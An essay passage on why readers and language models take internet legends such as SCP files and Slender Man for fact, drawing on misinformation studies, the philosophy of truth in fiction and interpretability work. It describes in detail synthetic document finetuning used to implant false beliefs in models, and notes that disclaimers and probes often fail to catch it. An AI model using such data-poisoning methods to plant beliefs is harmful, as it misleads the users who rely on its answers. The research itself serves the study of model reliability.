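The "Majestic 12" papers, supposedly secret US government documents, describe a disc-shaped aircraft crashing near Roswell, New Mexico, in 1947. A related memo, dated 14 July 1954 and addressed by Robert Cutler to General Nathan Twining, turned up in the US National Archives, which looks like excellent provenance. But the National Archives' *Project BLUE BOOK* points out that archivists file the series containing the memo by Top Secret register number, and the memo has no such number. No other document in its folder concerns Majestic 12.

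A forger could have typed a number on the memo as one more detail of style. But a forger usually cannot add a matching entry to a register that somebody else keeps. The item number of an SCP file leads only to the wiki's own list.

GAO, Congress's audit office, also asked the agencies that should have known about the papers. According to its *Comments on Majestic 12 Material* (1995), the Air Force, the National Archives and the Information Security Oversight Office knew of the material only from what people outside government had sent them. There was no evidence that it had originated in the executive branch.

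Events also leave traces in places that a storyteller doesn't control. If fourteen children had vanished in 1986 and a library had burned down a week later, there would be newspaper reports, police files, an insurance claim and many relatives. The three deaths in the toaster's case history would have produced death certificates, but nobody can look for them because black bars cover the family's surname. SCP Wiki's *A Few Examples Of Things Not To Do In An SCP* recommends hiding an object's location because the object could then be anywhere, even near the reader, but this also means the reader doesn't know where to look for evidence of it.

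A believer may answer that the agency destroyed the traces, as the SCP Foundation does in its stories. If so, a reader should expect to find no traces whether the story is true or invented. Finding none then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 999.

Several sources are better than one only if they did not copy each other. Suppose, again for illustration, that a witness's report is 20 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not. Three witnesses who have never been in contact multiply the odds by 8,000, which raises a probability of 0.1% to about 89%. If two of them repeat the first, the three together multiply the odds by only 20, and the probability rises to about 2%. The idea of building up other websites about Slender Man before creating his Wikipedia article relied on such copying. A researcher would have found several sources on the paranormal and conspiracy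 message boards that Yarish mentions, but they would all have repeated one thread.

### False advice in hospital notes

In February 2026 *The Lancet Digital Health* published a large test of how language models respond to false claims in different kinds of text. Mahmud Omar and colleagues had carried it out under the title *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*. They gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts. (Those are the figures in the journal's commentary, which University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* reproduces. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and more than a million prompts.)

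*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes three sets of material. The first was real hospital discharge notes, into each of which two physicians inserted a single false recommendation. The second was 140 pieces of health misinformation that physicians picked from more than 760 posts on public forums. The third was short invented cases, which Mount Sinai counts as 300. The researchers first asked each model neutrally whether the text contained anything medically wrong. They then repeated the claims with ten kinds of bad argument attached, such as an appeal to popularity or authority.

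Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with the neutral question, the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes and 8.9% of those in Reddit posts. Across all the material, the rate was 32%. Science-Based Medicine reports that it rose to 35% when the prompt said that a senior clinician endorsed the claim, and to 34% when the prompt warned of dire consequences. An appeal to popularity cut the rate to about one in eight.

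These averages combine models with very different results. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B-it accepted up to 64%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

The comparison does not establish that clinical style makes a model more likely to accept a false claim, because the notes and the posts contained different false claims. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) has that interpretation in its headline, and Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that the way a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. But the notes contained fresh errors, such as advice to drink cold milk for bleeding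 from an inflamed oesophagus. The posts contained myths already in circulation, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training data may have included rebuttals of them. Dennstädt writes of "the same or similar" false information in both settings, but the account of the design doesn't support that description.

The senior clinician's endorsement is a better test of authority because the claims stayed the same. It added only three percentage points. Even this comparison is imperfect, because in the sample prompts that Science-Based Medicine quotes, the neutral version asks the model to look for incorrect information, while the clinician version asks whether the statement is correct.

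The percentages should not be applied to legends. The discharge notes were genuine except for one sentence, and most advice in such notes is sound, so a model had some reason to trust them. Everything in an SCP file is invented. The researchers also asked the models to look for errors, which someone curious about a legend does not do. The models named in these reports date from 2025 or earlier. The study concerns text in a prompt, but other researchers have found that a source's prestige matters little in training.

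A famous legend such as SCP-173 probably resembles the Reddit myths, because many web pages identify it as fiction. An obscure new legend about a fairly plausible event, such as an accident at a closed research station, is closer to the altered hospital notes, and the high acceptance rate for those notes is a reason to worry about such legends. To measure the effect of style directly, researchers could invent legends, write each one as both an official file and a chatty forum post, and ask the same question about both.

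### Judging by style when there is no time to check

On one view, it is unfair to tell readers or language models to ignore a document's style, because style is often all they have to go on. People cannot check everything, and they accept bank letters and train timetables largely because they look right. A language model without a search tool cannot check a document against outside sources.

Style is a reasonable guide when the claim is ordinary and few people have a motive to fake it. If half of the files of some kind are genuine, the likelihood ratio of 1.5 raises the probability that a file in this style is genuine from 50% to 60%. A file about a living statue meets neither condition, because the claim is extraordinary and thousands of people write such files for fun. Language models make imitation even easier, because they can turn any story into a police report within seconds. As the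 share of imitations with the style rises from the example's 60% towards 90%, the ratio falls towards 1.

Readers often need only one well-chosen check. The National Archives could raise a serious doubt about the Cutler memo just by looking for its register number. Anyone who receives the toaster file by email can search for "SCP-426" and find the page with its votes and licence. But the check has to go beyond the document's format. Chatbots described bixonimania, an eye disease a researcher had invented, as real after fake scientific papers about it appeared online.

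A model without a search tool can still compare the story with what it learned in training. If fourteen children had disappeared in one town in 1986, a large model would probably have been trained on reports of it that never mention Slender Man, so its failure to recall any is good evidence against the story. This test is much weaker for a small accident in a remote place, because the model might have no information about it even if it had happened.

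## What a model learns from fiction written as fact

A language model without a search tool has to rely on its training to classify a story as true or invented, and for many legends, most of the training text is the legend itself. Fans have written thousands of pages about SCP objects without mentioning that the objects are invented. Researchers have tested something similar by generating thousands of documents about a false claim and training models on them. The models often came to treat the claim as true, in some cases even when every document opened with a warning that it was false. But a model can learn a lot about an invented person and still classify that person as invented, as models do with Sherlock Holmes.

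### How a disclaimer goes missing

In pretraining, a model makes each prediction from one stretch of text, usually a single web page or part of one. When it reaches the description of the toaster in SCP-426, the earlier tokens are the item number and the containment procedures. The wiki's "About Us" statement is on a different page, which may appear in training millions of pages earlier or later, or not at all. Developers usually strip menus and footers from web pages, so the licence at the bottom of an entry may also be missing.

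The statement that SCP files are fiction can still have an effect through the model's parameters. A model that has learned this from the "About Us" page or Wikipedia could in principle apply it to a file with no notice on it, but the training objective doesn't require it to. From the toaster file, a model could learn either that there is a story about a toaster that people refer to as "I" or that there is such a toaster. Both lessons make the next word of the file equally easy to predict, so training on the file alone doesn't favor either one.

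Training does not automatically favour the truth. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on text that contained both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. When the incorrect solutions followed a coherent false rule, the models gave the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability they divided between right and wrong answers. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would have given it 50%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the length of the answers. The study covered only mathematics in fairly small models, but it may be relevant to fiction because a carefully maintained fictional universe is also coherent.

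### Implanting a false claim

Synthetic document finetuning means training a model further on machine-written documents that present a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues used it in *Believe It or Not* (2025) to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B.

For each claim, the researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. One claim was that financial traders unconsciously favour prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. Its invented background included a Dr. Elena Marconi who discovered the effect in 2018, an Oxford institute that analysed 14 million trades, and brain scans from Stanford. A language model then listed suitable kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens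 each, in effect a documentary-style legend whose sources all agreed. The researchers trained the target model to predict the next token, as in pretraining, on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, which were added so that the model would not keep bringing up the claim.

The claims came in four degrees of plausibility, which have rough counterparts in legends.

| Kind of false claim | Example from the experiment | Comparable claim in a legend |
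|---|---|---|
| Blatantly false | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | A concrete statue kills people who look away |
| Subtly false | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | The arcade game Polybius gave players amnesia |
| Event that the model's earlier training contradicts | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 | Fourteen children vanished from one town in 1986 |
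| Event too recent for that training to contradict | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | A small accident happened at a remote research station |

Slocum and colleagues measured what they call belief depth in three ways. The first was generality, or whether the model used the implanted claim when nobody asked about it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. The finetuned models regularly used the implanted claims in all three kinds of task, though less often when the claim was blatantly false. An implanted belief about gravity also affected a model's estimate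 of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The second measure was robustness. The researchers told a model that someone had just finetuned it on something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim for four turns. Most implanted beliefs survived these tests, though the blatantly false ones were again the weakest. For comparison, the researchers put the claim in a model's prompt instead of finetuning the model on it. Prompted models used the claim readily but often abandoned it when challenged. Extra reasoning made little difference to the finetuned models. Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, rarely changed its position while reasoning, even when the researchers encouraged it to question its knowledge.

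These results were not always consistent within a single model. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. A model could likewise call SCP-173 fictional and still treat the statue as a hazard in a warehouse safety plan.

The third measure used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes that had learned to separate ordinary true and false statements classified most implanted claims as true. For a harder test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained new probes specifically to catch the false ones. These probes missed all the claims about very recent events and three of the five about earlier events, but caught the rest. The model may still have believed the claims that were caught, because the probes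 could have picked up quirks of the machine-written documents.

Belief usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, and the blatantly false claims took more. Varying the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to use the claim in other contexts. Consistency mattered more than realism. By that standard, Slender Man and the SCP Foundation should be fairly poor training material, because their writers contradict each other and nobody decides who is right. A legend with a single plot, like Kane Parsons's Backrooms series, may be easier for a model to absorb.

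Across several model families from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the fiction stayed level or grew with model size. This is a reason not to count on scale as a remedy, but it doesn't settle how current models behave, because the models tested are older and weaker than today's leading ones.

### Warnings, famous names and pretence

Slocum and colleagues tested the most obvious safeguard, a disclaimer at the top of every document, in an ablation (an experiment that changes or removes one ingredient to find out how much it matters). The short version described the document as synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version summarised the false account and listed the parts that were wrong, and another introduced the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". All of them weakened belief in the blatantly false claims but had little or no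 effect on belief in the other claims.

When the researchers asked directly whether such a document was trustworthy, the models detected the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. The experiment does not show whether the models did not use this ability during training, or used it but were still affected by the contents.

Printing "This is fiction" at the top of every SCP entry would therefore probably do little to stop a model from believing in an invented accident with ordinary details. It might weaken belief in a murderous statue, but few models are likely to believe in that anyway. The comparison may be a little too pessimistic, because the experimental warnings were strange sentences that the model had rarely if ever seen. Labels such as "a novel" and "short story" appear on a vast number of pretraining pages, often above text that differs from news in other ways, so a model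 has had more opportunity to learn what they imply.

Another ablation compared documents that named real, famous people and institutions with documents that named invented but believable ones and documents that named none. These changes made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, most of all on one where the model had to choose between two detailed technical accounts. But the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the loss of jargon may not have caused the drop. These results give little reason to think that naming a government agency in an SCP file makes a model more likely to absorb the story in training, though the name may impress a human reader.

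Prestige has more influence when a model reads competing sources in its prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models in this setting prefer sources with a better reputation, even when they can decline to choose. A model reading two conflicting passages can compare them, but in Slocum and colleagues' finetuning all 40,000 documents supported the same claim.

In one ablation, the researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents. They began each conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in which they described the false account, labelled it false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they later tested the model without those instructions, it did not believe any kind of false claim. With ordinary documents, the same approach prevented belief in the blatantly false claims but only reduced it for the rest.

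Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model behaves when it plays a role but did not change its ordinary answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. Part of the explanation may also be that the system prompt already contained the false account, so the model could give the required answers by following its instructions and had less to learn. That is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false account and gave no such protection.

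Regulars on a horror forum follow much the same instruction when they pretend that a story is true. But the instruction is usually an unwritten custom or a rule on a separate page, so when the story is copied into a model's training data, it is usually presented as fact without the instruction to pretend.

### Sherlock Holmes and the Ondari River

Finetuning on a false claim can also change a model's answers about things that have nothing to do with it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested this in Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked whether something was real or fictional, supplied the first words of the answer, "It is", and recorded how likely the model was to continue with each of the two words. The score for an entity $e$ was

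$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

averaged over three wordings of the question and three system prompts.

Every fictional entity was paired with a real one of the same type. In one set of 24 pairs the fiction was famous, so Hogwarts went with Eton College and Sherlock Holmes with Arthur Conan Doyle. The other set used made-up names that were new to the model, such as the mineral orrenite, paired with olivine, and the Ondari River, paired with the Irrawaddy. The researchers defined "reality separation" as the average score of the real entities minus the average score of the fictional ones. A separation of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model cannot tell them apart.

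| Fictional entities | Model | Average score, real | Average score, fictional | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Before finetuning | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous | After finetuning on one false claim | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Made-up names | Before finetuning | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Made-up names | After finetuning on one false claim | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The researchers finetuned 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a different false claim, and the figures after finetuning are averages over those models. Nearly all of the change came from the made-up names, whose average score rose from under 1% to about 34%. The models did not start doubting real things. The scores for made-up names probably rose because the training documents were full of invented people, institutes and theorems, all described with confidence. A model could learn from them that an unfamiliar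 name usually belongs to something real.

Sutradhar and Roger also trained one model on about a thousand false claims, with the relevant claim stated in the prompt before each document. It kept a separation of 0.842 on the made-up names. Like the result on pretence, this suggests that a model changes less when its prompt already accounts for the false text. However, this model's training also included ordinary conversations meant to preserve its other behaviour, which may have helped.

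The test has some weaknesses. The best answer about orrenite is "I have never heard of it", which the format does not allow. Some questions are ambiguous because *Wolf Hall*, listed as real, is both a real book and a work of fiction. Neither list contains an internet legend. The closest is Atlantis, which the researchers counted as famous fiction and paired with Pompeii.

There is also no comparison with a model finetuned on true documents about one narrow subject, so something other than the falsehoods may have caused the damage. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a small study that used probes, found similar effects from training on false claims and training on mathematics problems. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements was 0.88 before finetuning. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on false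 claims, a drop the study attributes to the falsehoods, but it also fell to 0.75 after training on the mathematics problems.

Made-up names seem to be harder to classify than famous fiction, even before finetuning. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a similar test with 146 real, fictional and made-up entities. The researchers first removed five that the original model could not classify correctly. Four were made up, and the fifth was fictional, which the model rated about half real.

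### Learning which sources to trust

Models might be less vulnerable if they learned during training that some sources are more reliable than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) gives the example that a Wikipedia article is more useful than a 4chan post for predicting other text. A model that picked up on this difference could learn more from Wikipedia and less from 4chan, where both the SCP Foundation and the Backrooms began.

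The experiment to test this idea used random strings of letters as sources. A line such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that, according to the source "qwerty", the alias "xyz" stood for Cleopatra. In the first stage of finetuning, the model was also trained on questions and answers about each alias. The answers always agreed with the reliable source and never with the unreliable one. If the unreliable source had claimed that "abc" was Socrates, the answers about "abc" would not be true of Socrates.

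In the second stage, the model saw only new aliases from both sources, with no questions or answers to show which source was right. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better when they came from the previously reliable source. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because the model learned something about how to learn without anyone designing the training to teach it. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs of a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

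*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) found something similar with more natural-looking sources. The finetuning data contained conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented outlets, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", and unattributed descriptions that each matched one outlet. The models learned to give the same answers as whichever outlet the unattributed descriptions matched more often.

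These findings seem to contradict the ablation in which famous names made no difference. One possible explanation is that a famous name on the web is a weak sign of reliability, since hoaxers and novelists mention the CIA as freely as reporters do. Each random string, by contrast, marked text that was either always reliable or always unreliable. Another is that reliability matters most when sources disagree, and Slocum and colleagues' documents never did. There were also so many of them that belief may already have been near its limit. Prestige could still affect belief in a claim that appears in only a few dozen documents.

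The evidence for learned trust is also fragile. In the experiment with aliases, the effect disappeared on some tests when the famous name came before the alias. In one test, the model learned more from a source it had never seen than from the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. They used only toy datasets and called for tests on the kind of data that real models train on. These results don't establish that a commercial chatbot has learned to discount claims from 4chan.

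### From training data to belief

The presence of internet legends in a model's training data doesn't by itself show that the model believes them.

1. The model trained on text that tells the legend.
2. It learned the legend's contents from that text.
3. The text gave no effective sign that the legend was fiction.
4. A model treats what it learns from unmarked text as true.
5. No other training text corrected the result.
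6. So the model believes the legend.

The first premise is probably true of the famous legends, but it is much less certain for a story that appears on one obscure page. Outsiders can rarely check, because most companies do not publish their training data.

There is good evidence that models can learn the contents of invented documents. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other web-style documents about events that never happened. They avoided fantasy and science fiction, and checked that GPT-4o could not answer their questions about the events without seeing the documents. They trained several models on 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models got better at answering questions about the invented events, and learned more from the varied documents than from plain lists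 of the same facts. Some of this improvement may have come from learning the general character of the documents rather than individual facts.

The third premise is often true of copied stories. It may also be true of some stories with a notice, since disclaimers had little effect on the more plausible claims.

The argument's fourth premise is not true in general. A model can correctly answer a question about an invented event without believing that it happened, just as a person can name Harry Potter's school without thinking that it exists. *FictionalQA* tests learning but not belief. Sherlock Holmes is a clear counterexample. Most of the stories about him are written as memoirs by his friend Dr Watson, with no note that Holmes is invented. Given its size, Qwen3-8B has almost certainly trained on a great deal of such text, yet before finetuning it gave the famous fictional entities, including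 Holmes, an average score of 0.002.

A model probably learns that a legend is fictional from other text, which is the subject of the fifth premise. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 pages in the training data mention a legend. On 950 of them, the writers stay in character and never raise the question of whether it is real. On the other 50, the writers discuss it from outside, with 45 calling it fictional and 5 calling it real. A model that copied these frequencies would complete "This legend is ..." with "fictional" nine times out of ten, even though the writers stay in character on 95% of the pages. Those writers have little influence on that sentence because they rarely state that a monster exists, just as a news reporter rarely states that London exists.

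Pages that present a legend as fact influence a model much more on tasks that resemble those pages than on direct questions about the legend. If a user asks for a checklist for guarding a legendary monster, these pages are the closest match, and the model may write one without mentioning that the monster is invented. This would explain how a model can correctly answer a direct question about a legend and still treat it as real in a practical task.

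An obscure legend may have only 20 pages about it, all presenting it as fact. A model may learn almost nothing from so few pages, in which case its answer is a guess based on the name and the kind of claim. Before finetuning, Qwen3-8B answered "fictional" for nearly all the made-up names. That is correct for a legend, but the same tendency could lead a model to call a real village fictional when hardly anyone has written about it. The experiment did not include any real things that obscure.

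A more basic objection is also that finetuning differs from pretraining. Slocum and colleagues trained their model on about 20 million tokens about one claim, at the very end of its training and with no documents disputing it. In a pretraining collection of ten trillion tokens, the same documents would make up two millionths of the text, and other pages might contradict them. Synthetic documents are also more alike than stories by different fans. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in documents they had generated at Apollo Research, a research organisation.

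Højmark and Scheurer also describe side effects that we wouldn't expect from ordinary pretraining. One of their models ended between 2% and 10% of its answers in gibberish, apparently because it had partly unlearned how to end an answer. Their models often recalled an implanted claim when asked about it directly but did not use it in other tasks. Slocum and colleagues' models did better at this, so the result depends on the training method and the task.

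This objection rules out any direct estimate of how many legends a commercial model believes, but the experiments are still relevant. They show that a model can absorb a false claim from one-sided text, and that a warning may not prevent this if the claim is plausible. Krestnikov's models, which were trained from scratch, also did not filter out a coherent false rule.

A model should therefore be most likely to mistake a legend for fact when the legend is plausible and thousands of pages present it as true while few describe it as fiction. Few legends may meet these conditions, because one that attracts so much writing usually gets a Wikipedia article too. But a single claim within a famous legend can also meet them. A model that has learned from many pages that Slender Man is fictional could still learn, wrongly, that he comes from old German folklore, which is far more plausible than the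 existence of a faceless monster.

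## True in the story, true in the world

People who know that Sherlock Holmes never existed still say that he lived in Baker Street, and a quizmaster who asks where he lived will mark "Paris" wrong. In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) explained this with an unspoken prefix. When we say "Holmes lives in Baker Street", we mean "In the Holmes stories, Holmes lives in Baker Street". The longer sentence is true, and it expresses an in-story truth, which is something that holds within a fiction whether or not it holds in the world.

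Other sentences about Holmes become false when the prefix is added. "Conan Doyle created Holmes" is true as it stands, but in the stories Holmes is a man whom no novelist created. Claims about SCP-173 need to be sorted the same way. Izumi Katō really did make the sculpture in the photograph, but it breaks people's necks only in the story.

### What makes a claim true in a story

A claim can be true in a story even if the text never states it. No story mentions Holmes's liver, but he surely has one. Lewis's rule uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Among the worlds where someone tells the Holmes stories as known fact, some differ least from ours in other respects. Whatever holds in all of those is true in the stories. People in our world have livers, so Holmes has one too. The size of his liver stays open because it varies among those worlds.

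This rule makes too many real facts true in a story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) explains. If Napoleon had exactly 100,001 hairs on his head at Austerlitz, then it is true in the Holmes stories that he did. In "The Speckled Band", Holmes works out that a snake killed the victim after climbing down a bell-rope. The species that Conan Doyle probably had in mind cannot climb ropes, so by this rule Holmes got the case wrong. Lewis therefore offered a second version, which replaces the real world with the world as nearly everyone in the author's community openly believed it to be. Conan Doyle's readers saw nothing wrong with the snake, so under this version Holmes was right. The second version also has odd results, such as making it true that God exists in a Victorian novel that never mentions God.

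Internet legends raise another difficulty, because their writers contradict one another. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, discussed a contradiction in the Holmes stories, where Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. Lewis came to prefer the rule that a claim is true in an inconsistent fiction if it is true in some consistent part of it. By this rule, it is true that Watson was wounded in the shoulder and true that he was wounded in the leg, but not true that he was wounded in both. Similarly, it is true that Slender Man has tentacles and true that he impales people on trees, but there may be no story that includes both details. A model that merges every version into one biography can therefore give him a combination of traits that no story does.

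### Fiction as something to imagine

Kendall Walton, another philosopher, started from what people do with a story. When children pretend that tree stumps are bears, the stumps are props in a game of make-believe, and wherever there is a stump, the players are supposed to imagine a bear. For Walton, a novel is also a prop, and what is true in the novel is what its readers are supposed to imagine. A newspaper report may be just as vivid, but the reporter is claiming that something happened. Walton (2013), in *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism*, uses "fictional" to mean true in the make-believe world, so calling something fictional does not imply that it is mistaken.

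Walton now thinks this definition was too broad, because a work can direct us to imagine something that is not true in it. García-Carpintero disputes Walton's examples and defends a version of the original idea, in which the rules for telling fiction differ from the rules for making assertions. Either way, the account is useful for legends because it treats a text as fiction based on a shared practice rather than its wording. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nothing in the wording reliably marks a text as fiction.

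Lewis and Walton agree about Holmes, but they would describe a deceived reader differently. Lewis would say that someone who takes an SCP file for fact has left off the prefix "in the story", while Walton would say that this person has come across a game of make-believe without noticing that people are playing. Lewis later moved towards Walton's view and wrote that storytellers pretend to pass on history while their audience pretends to learn it, which also describes a horror forum well.

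### An SCP file and its missing prefix

People often leave out the prefix, even in scholarly writing. The abstract of a chapter by Woods (2018), in *Sherlock*, begins "Born on January 6th, 1854, Sherlock Holmes died on March 5th, 1927," and then names the magazines that printed the first and last stories. The prefix belongs with the dates of birth and death but not with the magazines, and no word marks the change. Philosophers reading a book about truth in fiction can still tell which claims need it.

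An SCP file hides the prefix "in the story" more thoroughly than a novel does. A Sherlock Holmes novel has Conan Doyle's name on the cover, outside the story that Watson tells. The file on SCP-173 takes the form of the Foundation's own paperwork, and its in-story author is the Foundation. Lewis's rule for stories that pose as something else was to consider the worlds where the telling really is what it pretends to be. In those worlds, an employee of a secret agency typed out the containment procedures. It is therefore true in the story that an agency wrote the file, just as it is true in the story that the statue kills. Readers who use the item number and security warnings to decide whether to add the prefix are relying on details that are themselves part of the fiction.

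Readers can take even the disclaimer on the wiki's "About" page as part of the story, because its playful "or so it may appear" suggests that the disclaimer is a cover story. Lewis discussed a similar pretense within a pretense in an Australian song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, a one-eyed stockman who falsely boasts that he is the best at everything. Lewis could not say exactly how pretending to be a man who pretends differs from simply pretending, but listeners have no trouble with it. Regulars on the wiki get the joke about the disclaimer just as easily, but a reader who already suspects a cover-up might miss it.

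### A legend with no author

The vampire that children hunted in Glasgow in 1954 comes from a legend with no author or text. We can still say "in the legend, he ate two boys", but unlike a novelist, someone telling a legend may be claiming that it is true. Some of the children who brought sharpened sticks probably believed in the vampire, and others may have come for fun.

Many philosophers define fiction by what its author intends. For Gregory Currie, the author must intend readers to make believe the text, and to do so because they recognise this intention. That definition doesn't cover a story that nobody in particular made up. Walton's account doesn't require an author, and he accepted that natural cracks in a rock could be a work of fiction if they served as a prop in make-believe. Currie and other critics reply that people could treat the cracks as fiction, but could not discover that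 they had been fiction all along. This difference matters for a legend because people haven't agreed on how to treat it.

In Semeijn's (2023) refinement, what is true in a game depends on what the players commonly believe about the props. The children in the cemetery may have had no such common belief, even about whether they were playing a game. If so, "in the story" is the wrong prefix for claims about the vampire. "Children in the Gorbals said that" is safer, because the resulting sentence is true whether or not they were playing.

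The prefix "in the story" can also excuse a falsehood. In 1980 *The Washington Post* printed "Jimmy's World", a report that the journalist Janet Cooke had largely made up. It won a Pulitzer Prize, which Cooke later returned. The philosopher Harry Deutsch classes it as fiction masquerading as fact, but on most accounts it was not fiction, because Cooke asserted it. Saying that Jimmy existed "in the story" would make a false report seem harmless. The arcade legend of Polybius may have started as a hoax, so readers can't be sure whether the prefix fits its first telling.

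### A real place in an invented story

St Bartholomew's is a real London hospital, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Sherlock Holmes' London* describes it as where Holmes and Watson had their "legendary initial meeting". On a local-history site, Johnson, who edits *The Sherlock Holmes Journal*, writes that Conan Doyle was still practising medicine in Southsea when he wrote the first Holmes story. In the next sentence, Johnson writes that Watson has been sent home from Afghanistan as an invalid. Both writers know that Holmes and Watson are fictional, but a reader who has heard of the hospital and not of Holmes could take the meeting for part of its history.

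In such cases the prefix belongs to the claim, not to the place. The yellow room in the Backrooms photograph works like this:

| Claim about the room | In the story | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| It has yellow wallpaper | True | True in 2002 |
| It belongs to a maze of some six hundred million square miles | True | False |
| It is on the upper floor of a building in Oshkosh | Not true | True |

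Lewis's two versions give different answers about the date of the picture. Someone took it in June 2002, and the post that started the legend gives no date that conflicts with this, so under the first version it is true in the legend that the picture dates from 2002. It isn't true under the second, because hardly anybody on the forum in 2019 knew the date. The second answer seems better, since facts that emerged in 2024 should not change what the story was about in 2019. Those facts do, however, change what a good answer about the photograph has to contain.

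### How a model keeps a blue cup and a red cup apart

A language model that handles these cases well has to keep two answers about one thing and give the one that fits the question. Two papers from July 2026 examined how this works inside fairly small models. The first, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), used sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is", or just "The cup is". The two sentences came in random order, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour.

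The models mostly answered correctly, which they could do in two obvious ways. A model might store "blue" with a working label that marks it as Anna's belief, or it might store the colours in the same way and use the question to determine which one to fetch.

To find out, the researchers changed the models' internal activity while they were answering. At each token, a model's activity is a long list of numbers. The researchers used distributed alignment search to look for a small part of that activity, called a subspace, that controls the answer. They copy this part from one prompt into another and leave the rest unchanged. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", the copied part was carrying the colour.

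They first did this at the stored colour. A subspace they had found using only questions about Anna's belief changed the answers about reality almost as strongly as the answers about her belief. So the part of the activity that controlled the colour worked the same way for both.

In the second set of swaps, the researchers replaced the activity at the last token of the question with activity copied from a separate prompt about someone's belief. That prompt concerned a different object in a different colour, so the model would have answered with that colour if the copied activity had carried it. In every test case, a model that had been about to give the cup's real colour gave the colour Anna believed it to be. The copied activity had changed which answer the model retrieved. Steele and colleagues call this part of the activity a router.

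They found one router for questions about belief and another for questions about reality, and neither had much effect when used in place of the other. The table shows how much of a subspace's usual effect remained when they used it for the other kind of question.

| Model | Subspace at the stored colour | Router at the question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | at most 0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 |
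| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | at most 0.01 |

Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect. This suggests that the model normally uses the router, and that the search did not just find an artificial way to change its answers.

The title's claim that the separation "lives in routing" is easy to overstate. In one of the models, a simple classifier could tell perfectly from the activity at the colour word whether the colour came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality, so the information is present there. Steele and colleagues showed that activity at the question, rather than the subspace controlling the colour, selects between belief and reality.

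### Paintings, dreams and yesterday

The companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), is closer to legends than the work on belief because it includes fiction. It tests nine kinds of context, including paintings, films, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. In a typical prompt, a cup was blue in reality but green in a painting, and a short final sentence mentioned the cup without naming either context. From Qwen2.5-3B's activity at the final word, a classifier recovered the real colour 96% of the time and the painted one 94% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

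The researchers then asked whether a router for one context also worked for the others. They measured this with a transfer index,

$$\text{index} = \frac{f_{\text{other}} - f_{\text{random}}}{f_{\text{own}} - f_{\text{random}}}$$

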